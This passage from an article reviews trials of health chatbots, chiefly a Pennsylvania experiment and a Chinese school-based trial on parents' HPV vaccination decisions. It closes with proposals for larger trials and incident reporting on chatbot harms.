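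The Spanish result favours chatbots, while the Oxford trial found no advantage. These findings are compatible because the Spanish team scored what the systems returned and the Oxford team scored what people decided. Someone who uses a search engine can skip irrelevant pages, compare sources and favour a hospital's website over a forum. A chatbot spares people that work but gives them fewer chances to notice a mistake.

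The comparison is also getting harder to make because, as Finnegan points out, search engines now often display an answer written by a language model first. A control group told to "use a search engine" may read one model's answer while the other group reads another's.

### Parents and the HPV vaccine

The most careful test of whether a chatbot can do good in public health comes from the University of Pennsylvania. The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) prevents about 90% of the cancers the virus causes, including cervical cancer, but only around 60% of American adolescents have had it. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Each had a child who was old enough for the vaccine but, as far as the parent knew, hadn't had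 it.

The researchers assigned the parents at random to four groups of about 324:

- One group received no message.
- Another read their own government's material on the vaccine, from the CDC, the National Health Service or the Public Health Agency of Canada. It was 589 to 680 words long and stayed on the screen for at least three minutes.
- A third group talked for at least three minutes with a chatbot that ran GPT-4o in its usual style.
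- The fourth talked for as long with a version that wrote no more than three sentences at a time.

Both chatbots were told to encourage vaccination and were given each parent's main reason for hesitating. Before the experiment, parents rated their chance of vaccinating their child within a year at 27 out of 100 on average. They rated it again immediately afterwards, then at 15 and 45 days.

The team reported the effects as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of the ratings, after allowing for each parent's starting point:

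| Group | Effect at once, compared with no message | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Government material | 0.53 (margin of error 0.36 to 0.70) | A modest effect remained |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | No effect found |
| Chatbot, short replies | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.49) | No effect found |

An effect of 0.5 probably corresponded to a little over ten points on the 100-point scale. All three approaches therefore changed parents' minds at first, and the chatbot in its usual style did about as well as the official page. By 45 days the chatbot's effect had faded, but some of the page's effect remained. None of the approaches increased the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated.

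The chatbot with short replies may have done less well because it told parents less. It wrote about 370 words per conversation, compared with about 820 for the usual style. The researchers had expected a conversational tone to increase trust and engagement.

An experiment that keeps a leaflet on the screen for three minutes gives the leaflet an unusual advantage. In TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?*, Sehgal asked whether hesitant parents would spend that long on the CDC's page. The same article cites a survey in which the share of American adults who trust the CDC's advice fell from 75% to about 50% between 2022 and 2025, and parents who distrust the agency may never open its page.

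The experiment also made people stay with the chatbot, and about 11% of the parents in the chatbot groups started that part of the study but didn't finish it, compared with 3% in the other two groups. Technical trouble may explain some of this. The researchers estimated the missing ratings statistically, and their checks gave similar results.

The finding on vaccinations is weaker than it sounds. About 225 parents per group were still answering at 45 days. If 5% of children in one group had been vaccinated, chance could shift the difference between two groups by about four percentage points either way, so the trial could easily have missed a useful increase. Many families would also need more than 45 days to get an appointment.

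### A trial that counted bookings

A trial in China did find a change in behaviour. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, 2025) reports results for 2,671 parents of girls in 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province. Parents in a randomly chosen half of the classes had two weeks with a chatbot built to answer questions about the HPV vaccine. The other parents received only the usual local promotion. Most families in China pay for the vaccine themselves, and even the cheaper brands cost about $48 a dose.

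In the chatbot group, 7.1% of parents booked or obtained a vaccination for their daughter, compared with 1.8% in the other group. That is one extra family for every 19 offered the chatbot. Most of these parents had only made a booking, and some bookings may not have led to a vaccination. By the end of the two weeks, only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group had received the vaccine.

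About half of the parents in the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the other parents. The chatbot may have helped mainly by sending people to a clinic. Its users asked a median of 12 questions in sessions of about three minutes, most often about safety and side effects.

Parents' stated willingness to vaccinate fell slightly, and by about the same amount, in both groups, while bookings rose far more in one group than in the other. In the Pennsylvania trial, stated intentions rose but vaccinations didn't. In both trials, what parents said they would do was therefore a poor guide to what they did, and researchers who relied only on the questionnaire would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

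The Chinese trial does not show whether a good leaflet would have worked as well, because the other parents received nothing new. In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools*, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, senior author on the Pennsylvania study, makes this objection to many chatbot trials: "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn’t really a fair test."

Both trials used a chatbot set up to discuss one vaccine. They show that a model can help under good conditions, which is useful to know because most of the audits tested for failures, deliberately or accidentally. They don't show what happens when a parent asks an ordinary chatbot an ordinary question, as millions do.

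### Trials and incident reports that would settle it

To test whether benchmark scores predict results, researchers would have to give people models with very different scores and see whether the higher-scoring ones lead to better decisions. The Oxford trial compared only three models, which can be ranked in six ways, so a benchmark would match the trial's ranking by luck one time in six. With five models, that would happen only once in 120.

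People in the control group should use whatever they would otherwise have consulted, whether that is an official page, a search engine, a relative or nothing. The researchers should record what these people read, including any model-written summary at the top of their search results.

Such a trial wouldn't need to give anyone harmful advice. The chatbots and the alternatives are already available to everyone, so the researchers could offer half the participants a free chatbot subscription and encourage them to use it. They would measure beliefs before, just after and several months later. To measure behaviour, they could ask permission to check vaccination or screening records, which are more reliable than people's own reports.

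The trial would have to be large. If 5% of the control group vaccinate a child and the researchers want a good chance of detecting a rise to 7%, they need about 2,200 people in each group. The Pennsylvania trial started with 325. Testing five models against a control group would take more than 13,000 people. That would be expensive for a university, but far more people than that ask a chatbot about health every day.

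Even a trial of that size would usually miss rare injuries. If a chatbot seriously harms 1 in 10,000 people, the chance of seeing at least one case in a group of 2,200 is about 20%. Drug trials have the same problem, and regulators deal with it by collecting reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale. In Britain, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects through the Yellow Card scheme, which began after thalidomide caused severe birth defects.

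A similar scheme for chatbots would need the saved conversation, the date, the model's version, any pages the model retrieved and what the person did next. The doctors in the bromide case didn't have the conversation, so they couldn't tell a dangerous answer from a misunderstanding. Reviewers would then judge whether the answer probably contributed to the harm. The companies would have to supply the number of similar conversations, because ten reports among 1,000 conversations is a much higher rate than ten among ten million.

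Reports would still miss some kinds of harm. A family who never learned to phone the surgery first has no reason to complain about the chatbot. Nobody would report a fall in measles vaccination from 95% to 94% either, because each parent made one ordinary decision. Researchers can detect a change like that only by comparing groups, so the trials need to measure vaccinations as well as opinions.
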